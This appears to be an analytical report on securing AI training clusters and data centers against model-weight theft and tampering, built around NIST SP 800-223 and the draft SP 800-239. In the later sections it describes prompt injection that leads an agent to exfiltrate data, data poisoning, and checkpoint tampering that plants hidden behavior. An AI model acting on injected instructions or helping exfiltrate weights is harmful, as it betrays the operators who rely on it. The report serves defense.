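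Lin and colleagues suggest that administrators watch for sudden increases in corrected memory errors, which may reveal an attack, but warn that the error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. Stronger error correction and defenses inside the memory chips would help more. Operators can't add these to cards they already own, but they can stop unrelated tenants from sharing an affected GPU or node.

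### Why the fast network escapes the kernel

A program normally sends data through the kernel, which applies any firewall rules and passes the data to the network card. The kernel on the receiving machine then determines which program gets it. These steps take time, and a training run repeats them constantly.

RDMA removes the kernel from most of this work. A program registers part of its memory with the network card and receives a key. It gives the key and the memory's address to a program on another node, which can then read or write that memory through the two network cards. The receiving card checks the key without involving the kernel, so the kernel's firewall, SELinux and audit log can't stop or record individual transfers.

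The network itself usually makes few checks. *Enhancing HPC Security with a User-Based Firewall* (2016) explains that operators control internal HPC networks tightly enough to keep traffic private without encryption, but that these networks can't verify who is at the other end of a connection. According to Prout and colleagues, the message passing interface (MPI), the standard way for parallel scientific programs to exchange data, neither encrypts the data nor authenticates the processes exchanging it. Attempts to add these protections have attracted few users.

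SC-8 and SC-8(1) require organizations to protect data in transit, normally by encrypting it. NIST leaves these requirements unchanged for external connections but writes that encrypting internal traffic "may not be practical at this time." Operators may instead use private networks that don't route traffic to the outside. NIST expects internal encryption to become feasible as hardware and software improve.

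A private network is a reasonable defense against outsiders, but it protects much less against an intruder who controls a node inside it. Without partitions, that intruder can try to contact every other node. A cluster with several tenants always has people inside the network whom the other tenants don't trust. Partitions deal with most of this risk. Encryption adds protection if someone taps a cable or takes over a switch, but it can't hide data from an intruder who controls one end of the connection.

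NIST's judgment about how much encryption slows a network already looks dated for some clusters. Amazon's cloud uses network hardware to encrypt traffic between many types of machine, and Amazon's documentation reports no effect on network performance. NVIDIA also sells network cards that encrypt traffic in hardware. A company should confirm that the encryption covers RDMA on the machines it rents and, if the provider allows encryption to be turned off, time the same training step with and without it. Operators of older InfiniBand systems may still have good reason to rely on private networks and partitions.

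### What confidential computing adds and costs

Confidential computing protects data while a program is using it. The program runs in a part of the hardware that the host's operating system and the provider's staff can't read. Through a check called attestation, the customer can first demand a signed report on the hardware and firmware, and withhold its keys if the report is wrong. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence has published a prototype that uses hardware-based protections for containers in multi-tenant clouds.

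Guo and Tomlinson recommend confidential computing for AI data centers but give no figures for the slowdown it causes. NVIDIA's H100 GPU supports confidential computing by pairing with a protected virtual machine and encrypting the data that passes between them. The slowdown is small when a trained model answers requests. Researchers at ETH Zurich reported in 2025 that throughput on an H100 fell by 4 to 8 percent, and that the loss shrank as the GPU handled more text at once.

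Protection can slow training far more, because GPUs exchange gradients at every step. In January 2025, researchers at the University of Southern California reported that each step of protected training on four GPUs took eight times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for the worst-affected model. The GPUs had to encrypt and authenticate everything they sent one another, and larger models required more exchanges.

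NVIDIA designed its later Blackwell GPUs to encrypt NVLink traffic in hardware, and says they run at nearly the same speed with protection on. That would remove much of the slowdown from protecting exchanges within a rack. But a large run also sends gradients between racks over another network, so neither the four-GPU results nor NVIDIA's statement is enough to estimate how much the example run would slow down. Even a 5 percent loss of speed would be like losing about 410 of its 8,192 GPUs.

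A company that rents its cluster may accept that drawback because confidential computing separates the tenant from the people who run the hardware, which NIST's four zones do not. It offers little protection against a malicious package in the training image, because the package runs inside the protected environment and can read the same weights as the rest of the program.

### How Lincoln Laboratory separates users

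Andrew Prout and Albert Reuther, who helped write SP 800-223 and the overlay, and their colleagues describe the MIT Lincoln Laboratory Supercomputing Center's practical answer to many of these problems. They argue that nearly every HPC user writes code but few are trained software developers, so the system should contain the effects of bad code instead of relying on users to write it securely.

The center's most important measure is whole-node scheduling. Once one user's job starts on a node, only that user's other jobs may run there. This also improves reliability, since a program that runs out of memory can't crash another user's work. Users may log in only to nodes where they have a job running. They can't see other people's processes or jobs, whose names or commands are sometimes revealing. When a flaw in Slurm became public in 2020, the rule hiding processes had already made it harmless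 at the center.

The center also restricts each GPU to its assigned user, and a script clears it after the job. Users can share files only through approved project groups. They may run containers but must build them on their own computers, because nobody gets administrator rights on the cluster.

The center's network firewall filters connections by user instead of by address. When a program tries to open a connection, the firewall identifies the user who owns the program at each end. It allows the connection if both programs belong to the same user, or if the receiving program's owner has opened that program to a project group. The firewall checks only new connections, so it doesn't inspect every packet of a long transfer.

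The firewall covers much RDMA traffic indirectly, because most programs set up their RDMA connections over an ordinary network connection first. A program that uses InfiniBand's own connection manager bypasses the firewall, and an operator would need network partitions to close that gap. Prout and colleagues acknowledge the gap and a few smaller ones, such as file names that remain visible in shared temporary folders.

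An AI company could adopt most of these measures with Slurm. In Kubernetes, it could copy whole-node scheduling by reserving nodes for each team, but the firewall couldn't rely on Linux user IDs to tell which pods belong together, because pods from different teams may run under the same ID. Kubernetes network policies can separate ordinary traffic by namespace instead, but they normally don't control RDMA. If a team's jobs use the fast network, the operator would have to make the team's network partition match its reserved nodes, and update both whenever nodes are reassigned.

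## Does the data storage zone fit object storage and model checkpoints?

A team with its own nodes and network partition may still share storage with everyone else. Each fourteen-terabyte checkpoint in storage contains the whole example model, while one node's GPUs hold only a small share of it. NIST designed its data storage zone around parallel file systems, which control access very differently from object storage.

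### Trusting the node or checking the request

Parallel file system servers normally accept the user number in each request without verifying it, so someone with root on one node, or a rogue machine that mounts the file system, can expose everyone's data. Guo and colleagues warn against mounting file systems outside the system's boundary unless the protocol properly authenticates users. Some parallel file systems can authenticate users this way, or can confine a group of nodes to one directory.

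Guo and colleagues add that operators can't effectively separate administrative rights over this storage from those over the machines that use it. On a typical supercomputer, whoever administers the compute nodes can therefore also access the data.

Object storage checks the caller's permissions on every request, so an intruder with root on a node gets only the access that node's credentials allow. If those credentials open only one team's bucket, the intruder can't reach the other teams' data. Permissions can also let an identity write objects but not read or delete them, and root on the node doesn't change that.

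Object storage weakens a different assumption, that people can reach the data only from inside the system. An object store may accept a valid request from anywhere on the internet, so a thief with a stolen key doesn't need access to a node. A wrong setting on a bucket can also expose a file to everyone, while a wrong permission on a file system exposes it to other users of the cluster.

A company can combine the two kinds of protection. Major cloud providers let customers restrict a bucket to requests from a particular private network, so a thief needs both a valid credential and access to a machine inside that network. Researchers outside the network then have to connect through the access zone, as NIST intended.

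The overlay's wording works for object storage because NIST's AC-2 exception for mounted file systems fits a web request for an object just as well.

### Where the copies of a checkpoint are

Many recent AI clusters still mount a shared file system. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a 504-GPU cluster that trained a 102-billion-parameter model and saved its checkpoints to a network file system. Compute, storage and management traffic each had a separate physical network, much as NIST recommends, although the purpose was to keep them from slowing each other down. Lablup analyzed 523 checkpoint events from a 55-day period, about one every two and a half hours.

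Larger clusters can work this way too. *PRISM* (2026) reports tests on a system where about 8,000 GPUs share one eight-petabyte storage appliance. When every GPU in a test helped save a checkpoint, the slowest GPU took about half a second in the test with 256 GPUs, compared with 1.6 seconds in the test with eight.

Some operators keep training data and checkpoints on different file systems. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) describes training Apertus, an open 70-billion-parameter model, on up to 4,096 GPUs of a Swiss supercomputer. Other users' jobs on the shared file system had made the training speed erratic. The engineers moved the training text, 63 terabytes in about 2,800 files, to flash storage and sent a checkpoint every 250 training steps to a slower hard-disk system.

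Other operators rely on object storage. *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025) describes image and video models with on the order of ten petabytes of training data. Its developers found a network file system too expensive for that much data, so they streamed it from object storage over a 100-gigabit link. In *LLM training without a parallel file system*, Lockwood (2025) describes working on one of the world's largest supercomputers, which has no parallel file system. Lockwood's *storage for llm training* explains that training reads little data relative to the amount of calculation it involves.

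A checkpoint also leaves copies on its way to shared storage. Gossman, Maurya and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns*, trace its path from the GPUs to the node's main memory, then to local disks, and finally to a parallel file system or other shared storage. One checkpoint may consist of hundreds or thousands of files.

Engineers keep the nearer copies because failures are common. Meta's 54-day training run for Llama 3 had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. In *TierCheck*, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a prototype that stores frequent small updates in the memory of each node and of a neighbor in the same rack, and sends full checkpoints to remote storage less often. They tested it on only 16 GPUs, with models of up to 40 billion parameters. Their figure of 14 bytes per parameter for a full checkpoint matches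 the example's fourteen terabytes.

| Copy | Zone | What a thief needs |
|---|---|---|
| GPU and main memory | Computing | Control of the node; yields only that node's share |
| Memory of a neighboring node | Computing | Control of the neighbor |
| Local disk | Computing, although NIST describes such disks as a storage layer | Control of the node, possibly after the job has ended |
| Parallel file system | Data storage | Root on any node that mounts it, or a user account with permission |
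| Object storage | Data storage, possibly with a public web address | A credential that can read the objects |
| Copy at another site | Outside the system | Whatever that site requires |

The copies in the computing zone are the ones the company needs to worry about least. If the 1,024 nodes share the fourteen terabytes evenly, each holds about fourteen gigabytes of the checkpoint, too little to run the model. A thief who wants the whole checkpoint at once has to take it from the data storage zone or from another site's copy.

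### Are checkpoints worth backing up?

In discussing CP-1, which covers contingency plans, NIST says operators may not be able to back up everything because there is too much data and because intermediate results often change and have "little innate value." Operators may instead plan to rebuild the system, reload input data from outside sources, and train users to copy their results to an archive promptly.

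This is mostly right about recovery. Once a run has saved a new checkpoint, it rarely needs the old one. If the example run saved one every hour, it would write about 14 petabytes in six weeks, and nobody would want to back all of that up. But losing every copy of the newest checkpoint at the end of the sixth week would waste about 8.3 million GPU-hours. Training the largest Apertus model took just over six million.

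A checkpoint from the last day of training is nearly the finished model, and one from weeks earlier may still be worth stealing. Deleting old checkpoints therefore improves security as well as freeing space. If researchers want to keep some to study how the model developed, the company can move them to storage that the training job can't read.

Some projects can reload their input data more easily than others. The Apertus team got most of its text from established archives, and converting it into tokens took only about 60 node-hours, so the team could rebuild its dataset fairly easily. But ten petabytes would take more than nine days to transfer over a 100-gigabit link, and data that a company scraped from the web may no longer be available.

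CP-9 covers backups. NIST says that HPC systems often have temporary "scratch" storage that operators explicitly don't back up, and advises giving priority to configuration data and critical project data. Checkpoints are often stored on scratch storage. The Apertus checkpoints went to a hard-disk system of this kind, and the OpenGPT-X project at the Jülich supercomputing center used about 800 terabytes of scratch space, according to *Training LLMs on HPC Systems* (2025). An AI company that follows NIST's advice should list its latest checkpoints as critical data, because operators may not back them up by default.

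Backing up one full fourteen-terabyte checkpoint a day would be manageable. The backup needs to be in a separate account where the training job can't delete data, or an intruder with the job's credentials could destroy both copies. Many object stores can also keep earlier versions of an object or block its deletion for a set period, which helps against ransomware.

Each backup of a checkpoint is another complete copy that someone could steal. CP-9(8) requires operators to use cryptography to protect the backups they specify from disclosure and modification, and NIST added no HPC notes to it. A backup of a checkpoint may therefore be better protected against tampering than the original.

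### Tampering with a checkpoint

SI-7 requires organizations to detect unauthorized changes to software, firmware and information. On HPC systems, NIST limits this requirement to what the operator manages, excluding software that users install and information that they manage. On a training cluster, that exclusion can cover the training code, the dataset and every checkpoint. NIST also considers regular checks of an entire parallel file system infeasible.

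If an attacker altered the latest checkpoint, the run would soon load it, because large runs restart often. Changed weights could make the model worse or give it hidden behavior. Changes to the optimizer state could make training unstable, which engineers might mistake for an ordinary technical problem.

A checkpoint can also carry malicious code. Gossman and colleagues explain that training software typically uses pickle, a Python module, to save the parts of a checkpoint other than the large arrays of numbers. Loading a pickle file can run commands hidden in it, so one altered file could let an attacker take over every node that loads it. Training software can refuse to run such commands, and operators should check that their restart scripts don't turn this protection off.

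NIST's objection to checking a whole file system doesn't apply to checking a checkpoint as the job writes it. SP 800-223 itself recommends hashing. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and a changed file produces a different one. In the example, each node would have to hash about fourteen gigabytes. A processor core that hashes one gigabyte a second would take fourteen seconds, and training could continue during that time. The nodes would check the hashes again before resuming from the checkpoint.

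The job must not be able to change the stored hashes, or an attacker could replace a file and its hash together. A separate account in the management zone would be a suitable place for the hashes.

Training data is easier to protect because it doesn't change during the run. The Apertus engineers could have hashed their 2,800 files once and checked each file when a node first read it.

Hashing can't detect tampering that happens before the hash is computed. An intruder who controls a node while it writes a checkpoint can alter the weights before the node hashes them. If someone planted harmful text in the dataset before the company hashed it, the hashes would still match. Guo and Tomlinson call data poisoning a major threat and want operators to track where their data came from, which the overlay's version of SI-7 doesn't require for users' data.

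### Whom does encryption keep out?

In its one-sentence note on SC-28, the control for stored information, NIST says operators may protect different storage systems in different ways, taking speed and risk into account. SC-28(1), which requires encryption for the information an operator specifies, has no HPC note. A company could comply without ever deciding whether that information includes its checkpoints.

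Storage systems usually encrypt a whole disk or bucket and decrypt the data for every authorized request. This protects the weights if someone steals a disk or discards one carelessly, but a thief using a training pod's credentials still receives readable weights.

Guo and colleagues note that encrypting a whole file system doesn't separate one user from another. They recommend separate keys for users or groups where possible, so that even an administrator without the key can't read the data. If a company rents its cluster, separate keys could also stop the provider's storage staff from reading its data, as long as the company keeps the keys where the provider can't use them. But the pods need a key to resume training, so an intruder who controls a pod may be able to use that key too.

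The company can reduce this risk by letting pods read checkpoints only when they need to. During normal training, their credential would let them write checkpoints but not read them. After a failure, a small service would give each pod a second, short-lived credential that could read only that pod's piece. Lablup measured an average loading speed of about 150 gigabytes per second on its cluster. At that speed, the pods would load fourteen terabytes in about a minute and a half, so a credential that lasted half an hour would be more than enough. An intruder on one node could then steal one piece during a restart, instead of the whole model at any time.

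This scheme takes some work to run. If the job restarts with a different number of nodes, the software has to divide the pieces differently, and pods may need to read several pieces. Engineers who test unfinished models also need the complete weights, so the company has to protect their credentials separately. The scheme would fail on an ordinary parallel file system as soon as an intruder gained root, because the intruder could then pose as a user who is allowed to read everything.

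### Limiting how fast data can leave

A thief who can read a checkpoint still has to transfer it out of the data center. Guo and Tomlinson suggest that some high-security AI data centers could limit the speed of the gateways where data enters and leaves, but they give no figures. The following times assume that the thief can use the connection's full bandwidth.

| Outbound speed | Weights only (2 terabytes) | Full checkpoint (14 terabytes) |
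|---|---|---|
| 400 gigabits per second | 40 seconds | Under 5 minutes |
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 3 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 13 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 19 days | 130 days |

The transfer times for the weights matter most, because a thief doesn't need the optimizer state. The supercomputing center that trained Apertus has 400 gigabits per second of external bandwidth. At that speed, the weights would be copied out before anyone could read an alert. At 10 gigabits per second, an automatic system might cut the connection in time. At 100 megabits per second, staff who saw the alert the next morning could still stop most of the copy from leaving.

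The limit only delays theft, so the 44 hours help the company only if someone is monitoring for it. A training run lasts for weeks, so a patient thief could stay well below the limit. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) also warns that thieves can compress weights before sending them, which would shorten all the times in the table.

A stricter approach is to cap the total amount of data that leaves. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only ten gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than ten gigabytes, whatever method they used. Ten gigabytes is half a percent of the example model's uncompressed weights. Strict caps can also block answers to legitimate users, but a cluster used only for training has no such users, so it can accept a much lower cap than one that serves a model to the public.

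The company does have other legitimate transfers. At 100 megabits per second, sending the finished weights to the data centers that will serve the model would take almost two days, which a company could tolerate once. Daily backups of a full checkpoint to another site would be impossible, because each copy would take thirteen days. Sending unfinished models to another data center for testing would be similarly slow. The company would need a faster, closely guarded route for approved transfers, with fixed destinations and a second person's approval. Incoming data could still arrive at full speed.

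A limit that applies to everyone is harder to justify at a shared supercomputing center, where many scientists need to send out large results. Limits on individual projects would restrict them less. Coles and colleagues describe how one project's traffic can affect everyone else at such a center. During the Apertus project, web-crawling from their example center sent out so many requests that internet providers received alerts resembling those for a denial-of-service attack. If the providers had blocked the center's addresses, they would have disrupted unrelated research. The center has since changed its procedures and monitoring.

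Object storage makes it harder to decide where to put the limit. Writing a fourteen-terabyte checkpoint within an hour takes about 31 gigabits per second, so the bucket has to be on the cluster's side of any slow gateway. But if the bucket also accepts requests from the internet, a thief can read it directly without going through the gateway. Cloud services can also copy objects between customers' accounts within the provider's own network, without using the cluster's outbound connection.

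A company that relies on a rate limit therefore has to close those other routes. It can restrict the bucket to its own private network, forbid copies to outside accounts, and stop pods from writing to buckets the company doesn't own. It should also log checkpoint reads, even though NIST gives storage a low priority for logging. Training jobs normally read a whole checkpoint only when they restart, so the company should investigate any full read at another time.

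## How does NIST itself adapt the zones to AI data centers?

NIST adapts the four zones to AI data centers in SP 800-239, which is still a draft. In it, Guo and Tomlinson compare AI data centers with HPC systems, list the threats and suggest basic measures against them, as groundwork for later guidelines. They cover inference as well as training, which explains many of their changes to the zones. A data center that serves a model to the public takes requests from strangers, while the example cluster takes jobs only from the company's employees.

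### The same four zones with new contents

The access zone changes most. On a supercomputer it mainly handles logins and file transfers. In an AI data center it also contains an AI gateway, through which outside applications send requests to the models. The gateway passes each request to a suitable server, counts the tokens each customer uses, limits each customer's request rate, and filters prompts and answers for forbidden or sensitive content.

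An ordinary API gateway can check permissions precisely because each request names a particular function and often a particular record. A prompt is free text, and its wording doesn't show everything the model might do in response. Guo and Tomlinson think the usual permission checks are often inadequate for AI services, so they recommend evaluating prompts before the model receives them. They also want operators to log queries and answers. In a distillation attack, for example, someone trains a cheaper copy of a model on its answers to a very large number of questions. Each question looks legitimate, so operators can detect the attack only from the pattern across many queries.

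The gateway may also be in the computing zone, for example when AI agents inside the data center call a model. A cluster used only for training may not need one.

Data also crosses the boundary more often. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system looks up outside documents, such as a company's files, before the model answers a question. Operators also import training data and may share finished models with other organizations. This traffic all passes through the access zone and exposes it to more attacks.

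The data storage zone mainly uses object storage, with file systems and databases for faster work. The computing zone is densely packed with accelerators, whose high-bandwidth memory holds weights and gradients. During inference, it also holds the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to process a whole conversation again for every new word. That memory can therefore expose users' private text as well as the company's weights.

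The management zone works much as it does on a supercomputer, but its staff have more to monitor. They track who reads training data, look for malicious prompts and collect evidence for auditors, usually through a security operations center.

Guo and Tomlinson want automatic, real-time logging wherever a system handles data, and monitoring of the traffic between processes. This conflicts with the overlay, which ranks the computing zone last for logging because a thousand nodes can overwhelm the logging service. Guo and Tomlinson acknowledge that the size and speed of AI clusters make logging and monitoring difficult, but they don't say which advice an operator should follow. On the fast network, operators may be unable to monitor traffic as they recommend. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a survey of existing standards by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, concludes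 that accelerator networks have no points where security equipment could inspect or block traffic.

### Fourteen kinds of threat

Guo and Tomlinson list their threats under 14 headings without ranking them. The table groups the headings by how they compare with the threats in SP 800-223.

| Threat | Origin | What AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual environments | HPC | Intruders could manipulate model weights |
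| Denial of service | HPC | Prompts that need heavy computation can overload a model |
| Supply chain | HPC | Attackers can poison datasets and ready-made models |
| Insiders | HPC | AI agents with access count as insiders |
| Firmware | HPC | Malicious code may outlast a tenant's rental of a server |
| Scale | Worse with size | Hardware fails daily or hourly |
| Compliance and logging | Worse with size | Operators must trace data from its arrival to its effect on the weights |
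| Silent data corruption | Worse with size | One chip's wrong result can spread through a model |
| Training at several sites | Worse with size | Training traffic leaves the building |
| Multiple tenants | Worse with sharing | Tenants may share one accelerator |
| Accelerator flaws | Worse with sharing | Tenants may read or alter data in GPU memory |
| Data quality and provenance | New | Poisoned data can change a model's behavior |
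| Attacks through prompts | New | Ordinary text can carry an attack |
| AI-powered attacks | New | Attackers can exploit newly found flaws faster |

The groups overlap. For instance, supply chain attacks are an old problem, but the draft's examples come from AI software. In December 2022, attackers slipped a malicious package called torchtriton into the software required by test versions of PyTorch, a common training library. In 2024, a criminal group called NullBulge poisoned code on Hugging Face and GitHub, two sites where developers share models and programs. The example company's training image contains a lot of outside software, so it faces the same risk.

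Most of the prompt attacks target models that outsiders can query. Besides distillation, Guo and Tomlinson describe attackers who map a model's categories and capabilities by querying it repeatedly, or who vary their inputs until they find a weakness. Neither attack works on a model that is still in training and has no outside users. Prompt injection, in which malicious text overrides a model's instructions, can still threaten a training cluster if AI agents run there and read files from outside.

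AI-powered attacks threaten every kind of computer, especially those that are patched slowly. The draft gives weak evidence of how fast these attacks are growing. It says the average time between a flaw's disclosure and its first known use has fallen by "more than 1,000" since 2018, but gives no unit. If that time is now short, the overlay's vague advice about jobs that run past a patching deadline becomes harder to defend.

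### Tenants, model owners and operators

Suppose a hospital sends patient records to an AI company's model, which runs in a cloud provider's data center. The hospital wants to keep the records private. The company wants to keep the model's weights from both the hospital and the provider. The provider has to run other people's software without letting it damage the machines or reach other customers. Guo and Tomlinson call this a three-way "Trust Dilemma" among tenants, model owners and operators.

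The four zones can't be relied on to keep the provider from reading the records or the weights, because the provider's staff may administer all four. Confidential computing does prevent this, but it also prevents the provider from checking that the software is harmless.

The draft's advice on logging makes this harder. If the provider runs the AI gateway and logs every prompt and answer, its logs will contain the patient records that confidential computing is meant to hide. The AI company could run the gateway inside the protected environment, but then the hospital would have to trust it with the logs. Guo and Tomlinson recommend both logging and confidential computing without addressing this conflict.

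The draft also doesn't divide the work among the three parties. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that the draft treats security as a shared responsibility but emphasizes operators more when it discusses measures. The firm advises companies on commenting to NIST, so it has a professional interest in how NIST assigns these duties. Its reading is still fair. A cloud provider can protect a gateway, but only the AI company can decide which of its engineers may read a checkpoint.

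The example training run is simpler because the company is both the tenant and the model owner. The company still has to protect its weights from the provider, and the provider has to protect its hardware from the company's code.

### Training across several sites

A single site may not have enough power, cooling or space for the largest training runs. Guo and Tomlinson give the example of Microsoft, which connects data centers in different places with dedicated fiber-optic cables so they can train one model together.

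They warn that such links expose internal networks to public infrastructure, where attackers could intercept or alter traffic. Dedicated cables reduce the exposure, but they still run long distances outside any building the company guards.

Suppose the example company put eight of its sixteen model copies at a second site. Each time all the copies averaged their gradients, each site would have to send the other about two terabytes, as much data as the weights. The company couldn't put the outbound speed limits that could slow a thief on this link, because they would make it useless for training. An intruder might therefore copy the weights to the second site at full speed and look for a weaker exit there. Someone who could alter the gradients between the sites could also change the model.

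The overlay allows unencrypted traffic inside an HPC system but not on external connections. A cable between two cities should count as external even when the same company owns both ends. The draft doesn't say this, or whether two sites form one computing zone or two separate systems. None of its recommendations specifically addresses threats to traffic between sites.

The company could treat each site as a separate system with its own management zone and encrypt everything on the link. Administrator credentials from one site should not work at the other. Software that exchanges gradients less often would reduce the traffic and might make some speed limit possible.

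### Chips that miscalculate

Silent data corruption occurs when a processor returns a wrong answer without reporting an error. Some defective chips pass the manufacturer's tests, so a cluster with thousands of accelerators may well contain a few. Guo and Tomlinson recommend software checks, hardware screening and redundant copies of data, and cite Google's use of several layers of checks.

In the example run, averaging would spread one bad gradient to all sixteen copies of the model. Hashing the checkpoint wouldn't reveal an error that occurred before the hash. Comparing the copies' weights would expose a chip that miscalculated while applying an update, because its copy would no longer match the others. The comparison would miss an error that entered the average, because all the copies would contain the same error.

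This threat can arise without an attacker, but it makes attackers harder to find. Engineers who see a strange jump in the model's error rate may not know whether to replace a GPU or start a security investigation. Running the same calculation on a different node can help them decide.

### Attacks below the operating system

Firmware is the built-in software that starts and controls a computer's parts. It runs with high privileges, and malicious firmware can remain after an administrator reinstalls the operating system.

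The draft focuses largely on the baseboard management controller (BMC), the small processor behind the remote management interfaces that SP 800-223 places on a private network. Administrators can also use it to install firmware and control how the machine boots. Guo and Tomlinson cite research that found ways to steal a BMC's credentials, take it over through insecure APIs and move from it to the server. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends putting these controllers in the most protected class of network, along with the other systems that manage the cluster, because one break-in there can spread to every machine.

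The draft also covers UEFI, the firmware that starts a server and loads its operating system. Attackers can hide code in a special partition of the disk or in a memory chip on the motherboard. Replacing the disk doesn't remove code hidden in the chip. According to Guo and Tomlinson, these attacks become feasible after an intruder takes over a BMC, or when a provider rents out whole physical servers, which gives tenants full access to them.

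Renting out whole servers is one of the best ways to keep tenants apart, but the provider must check the firmware as well as clear the GPUs between tenants, or one tenant could leave malicious code for the next. Prout and colleagues' scheduling rule in Lincoln Laboratory's supercomputing center is less exposed to this risk, because users there get a whole node without administrator rights.

### The recommendations

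In the draft's three pages of recommendations, Guo and Tomlinson call for a stronger access zone, more monitoring, and final human approval for actions with serious consequences. Their example is putting a model into production, where weak controls could let someone release the wrong version by accident. A company could apply the same rule to sending weights out of the data center.

They also recommend workflows that survive hardware failures. With a technique called dynamic replay, the remaining nodes recompute only the part of a training step that a failed node lost, so the job doesn't have to restart from a checkpoint. This saves GPU time and may also improve security, because an unexpected checkpoint read is easier to notice if the job reads whole checkpoints less often.

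Finally, the draft advises operators to plan for security from the start and to test and monitor compliance continuously. SP 800-223 already gives similar advice about planning, and the draft adds few details an engineer could act on.

### Can zero trust and trusted hardware work together?

The recommendation that affects the zones most is zero trust, an approach in which no request is trusted because of where it comes from. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Attestation is All You Need* that it replaces broad network perimeters with continuous decisions about identities, devices, services and resources. NIST published a general architecture for zero trust in 2020. Under this approach, a storage server would check a request from a node inside the cluster as carefully as one from the internet.

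Guo and Tomlinson discuss zero trust under the heading "Zero-Trust vs. Nurturing Trust," together with confidential computing and hardware roots of trust. A hardware root of trust is a component that an attacker can't alter and that checks the first firmware to run. That firmware then checks the next program, and so on up to the operating system. In the draft, they say organizations can balance the two approaches by using both, but they don't explain how the two would work together.

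A service that verifies every device needs evidence that the device is in its expected state, and a root of trust can supply it. In the example cluster, each node could go through attestation when it starts, and a service in the management zone would issue checkpoint credentials only to nodes with approved firmware and operating systems. This check would miss an intruder who broke in through a flaw in a running program, because everything that loaded at startup would still be genuine.

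This arrangement still requires trust, but in the companies that make the chips rather than in the network. That is uncomfortable because Guo and Tomlinson themselves describe the AI hardware supply chain as concentrated and poorly secured.

### Zero trust against the zones

One could argue that zero trust makes the zones pointless. NIST's overlay lets people move between nodes without multi-factor authentication, allows unencrypted internal traffic and accepts sparse logs in the computing zone. These exceptions all assume that the inside is safer than the outside. Zero trust assumes that an intruder is already inside, so an operator who accepts it loses the main justification for the exceptions. The zones could then exist in name only, with every real decision based on identity. Lowell Wofford's case against a single perimeter rests on similar reasoning.

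A zone boundary can stop some attacks that identity checks miss. Li and colleagues explain that an AI agent following an attacker's hidden instructions still has its user's valid credentials, so it passes every identity check. If the computing zone has no route to the internet, the agent can't send the data out directly. But Li and colleagues also point out that agents usually need an encrypted connection to an outside language model, which gives them a way to send data out. An AI company could close that route by running the agents' model inside the cluster.

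The fast network is another reason to keep the zone boundaries. RDMA transfers bypass the kernel for speed, and a full identity check on each one would defeat that purpose. Network partitions, a form of zoning, are therefore the practical protection for this network, while zero trust applies better to the API server, object storage and the gateways.

Isambard-AI shows that one site can use both zones and zero trust. Alam and colleagues drew on SP 800-223 and NIST's zero trust architecture, and their system combines separate zones with short-lived credentials. Zero trust can supplement the zones, but an operator who adopts it needs to review the overlay's exceptions and keep only those with another justification. The exception for node-to-node logins without a hardware key would survive, because a parallel job can't work otherwise. Leaving traffic unencrypted would be harder to justify on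 hardware that can encrypt it at full speed.

Whether zero trust prevents theft of a model after one component is compromised depends on the component. If an intruder takes over a program that is allowed to read the whole checkpoint, the storage service will accept the program's credentials and send it the weights. Guo and Tomlinson therefore overstate what zero trust can do when they write that it prevents theft even if one component is compromised.

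### What the draft leaves out

Guo and Tomlinson name Kubernetes only twice in the body of the draft, once as an increasingly important scheduler and once as an example of cloud technology. They don't mention its API server or the cloud accounts that can change a whole cluster. They write far more about the AI gateway, which handles outsiders' prompts, than about the service through which researchers and administrators control the machines. Their statement that the management zone works much like a supercomputer's is least accurate for clusters like the one in the example.

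The draft doesn't cite controls by number, partly because it analyzes threats and leaves requirements for later. An operator who agrees that the access zone needs more protection still has to work out which of the overlay's 288 controls to change. The draft also says that sorting raw data, intermediate data and models by their security needs is very important, but it doesn't sort them. In February 2026, five months before the draft came out, the Foundation for American Innovation called for standards that explicitly treat weights and checkpoints as critical data, and for a common vocabulary for incidents such as checkpoint tampering.

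The draft leaves facilities, staff and the supply chain to a related project, though supply chain and insider threats are among its 14 headings. NIST gave some of these subjects their own sessions at its July 2026 workshop, where Tomlinson presented a framework for the whole data center. Another speaker covered emanations, which are stray signals that can leak information from equipment.

The division of work is reasonable because experts on Kubernetes may know little about cooling, but it leaves gaps where the two subjects meet. For example, an attacker who reached the cooling controls through the management network could stop a training run without accessing a server, and both halves of the work might miss that path.

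### The AI Action Plan and the draft's future

The draft's introduction cites the Trump Administration's *2025 AI Action Plan*, which calls for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers. The plan gives the lead to the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST, including its AI center, with help from industry.

*A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* describes the draft as implementing that call, but the draft does so only in part. Under a heading about military and intelligence use, the plan calls for data centers that can resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors." The draft mentions state-sponsored attackers but offers basic recommendations, and it doesn't automatically apply to national security systems. Guo and Tomlinson themselves write that AI data centers still lack established security standards. The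 military has some part in the wider effort, since its supercomputing program helped organize the July workshop, according to NIST's *Securing AI Data Center*.

The final guidance may matter to private companies even though it is voluntary. Wiley Rein notes that other NIST publications have become conditions of federal contracts, and thinks this one could too. An AI company that sells to the government might then have to follow it.

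NIST's AI center has changed during this work. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reorganized and renamed it in June 2025, according to the House Science Committee (2026). In September 2026, President Trump told agencies to stop saying "artificial intelligence," according to *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (Morales, 2026). By October the center was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026) cites a report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House, but doesn't name them, so the effect on the data center work is unclear.

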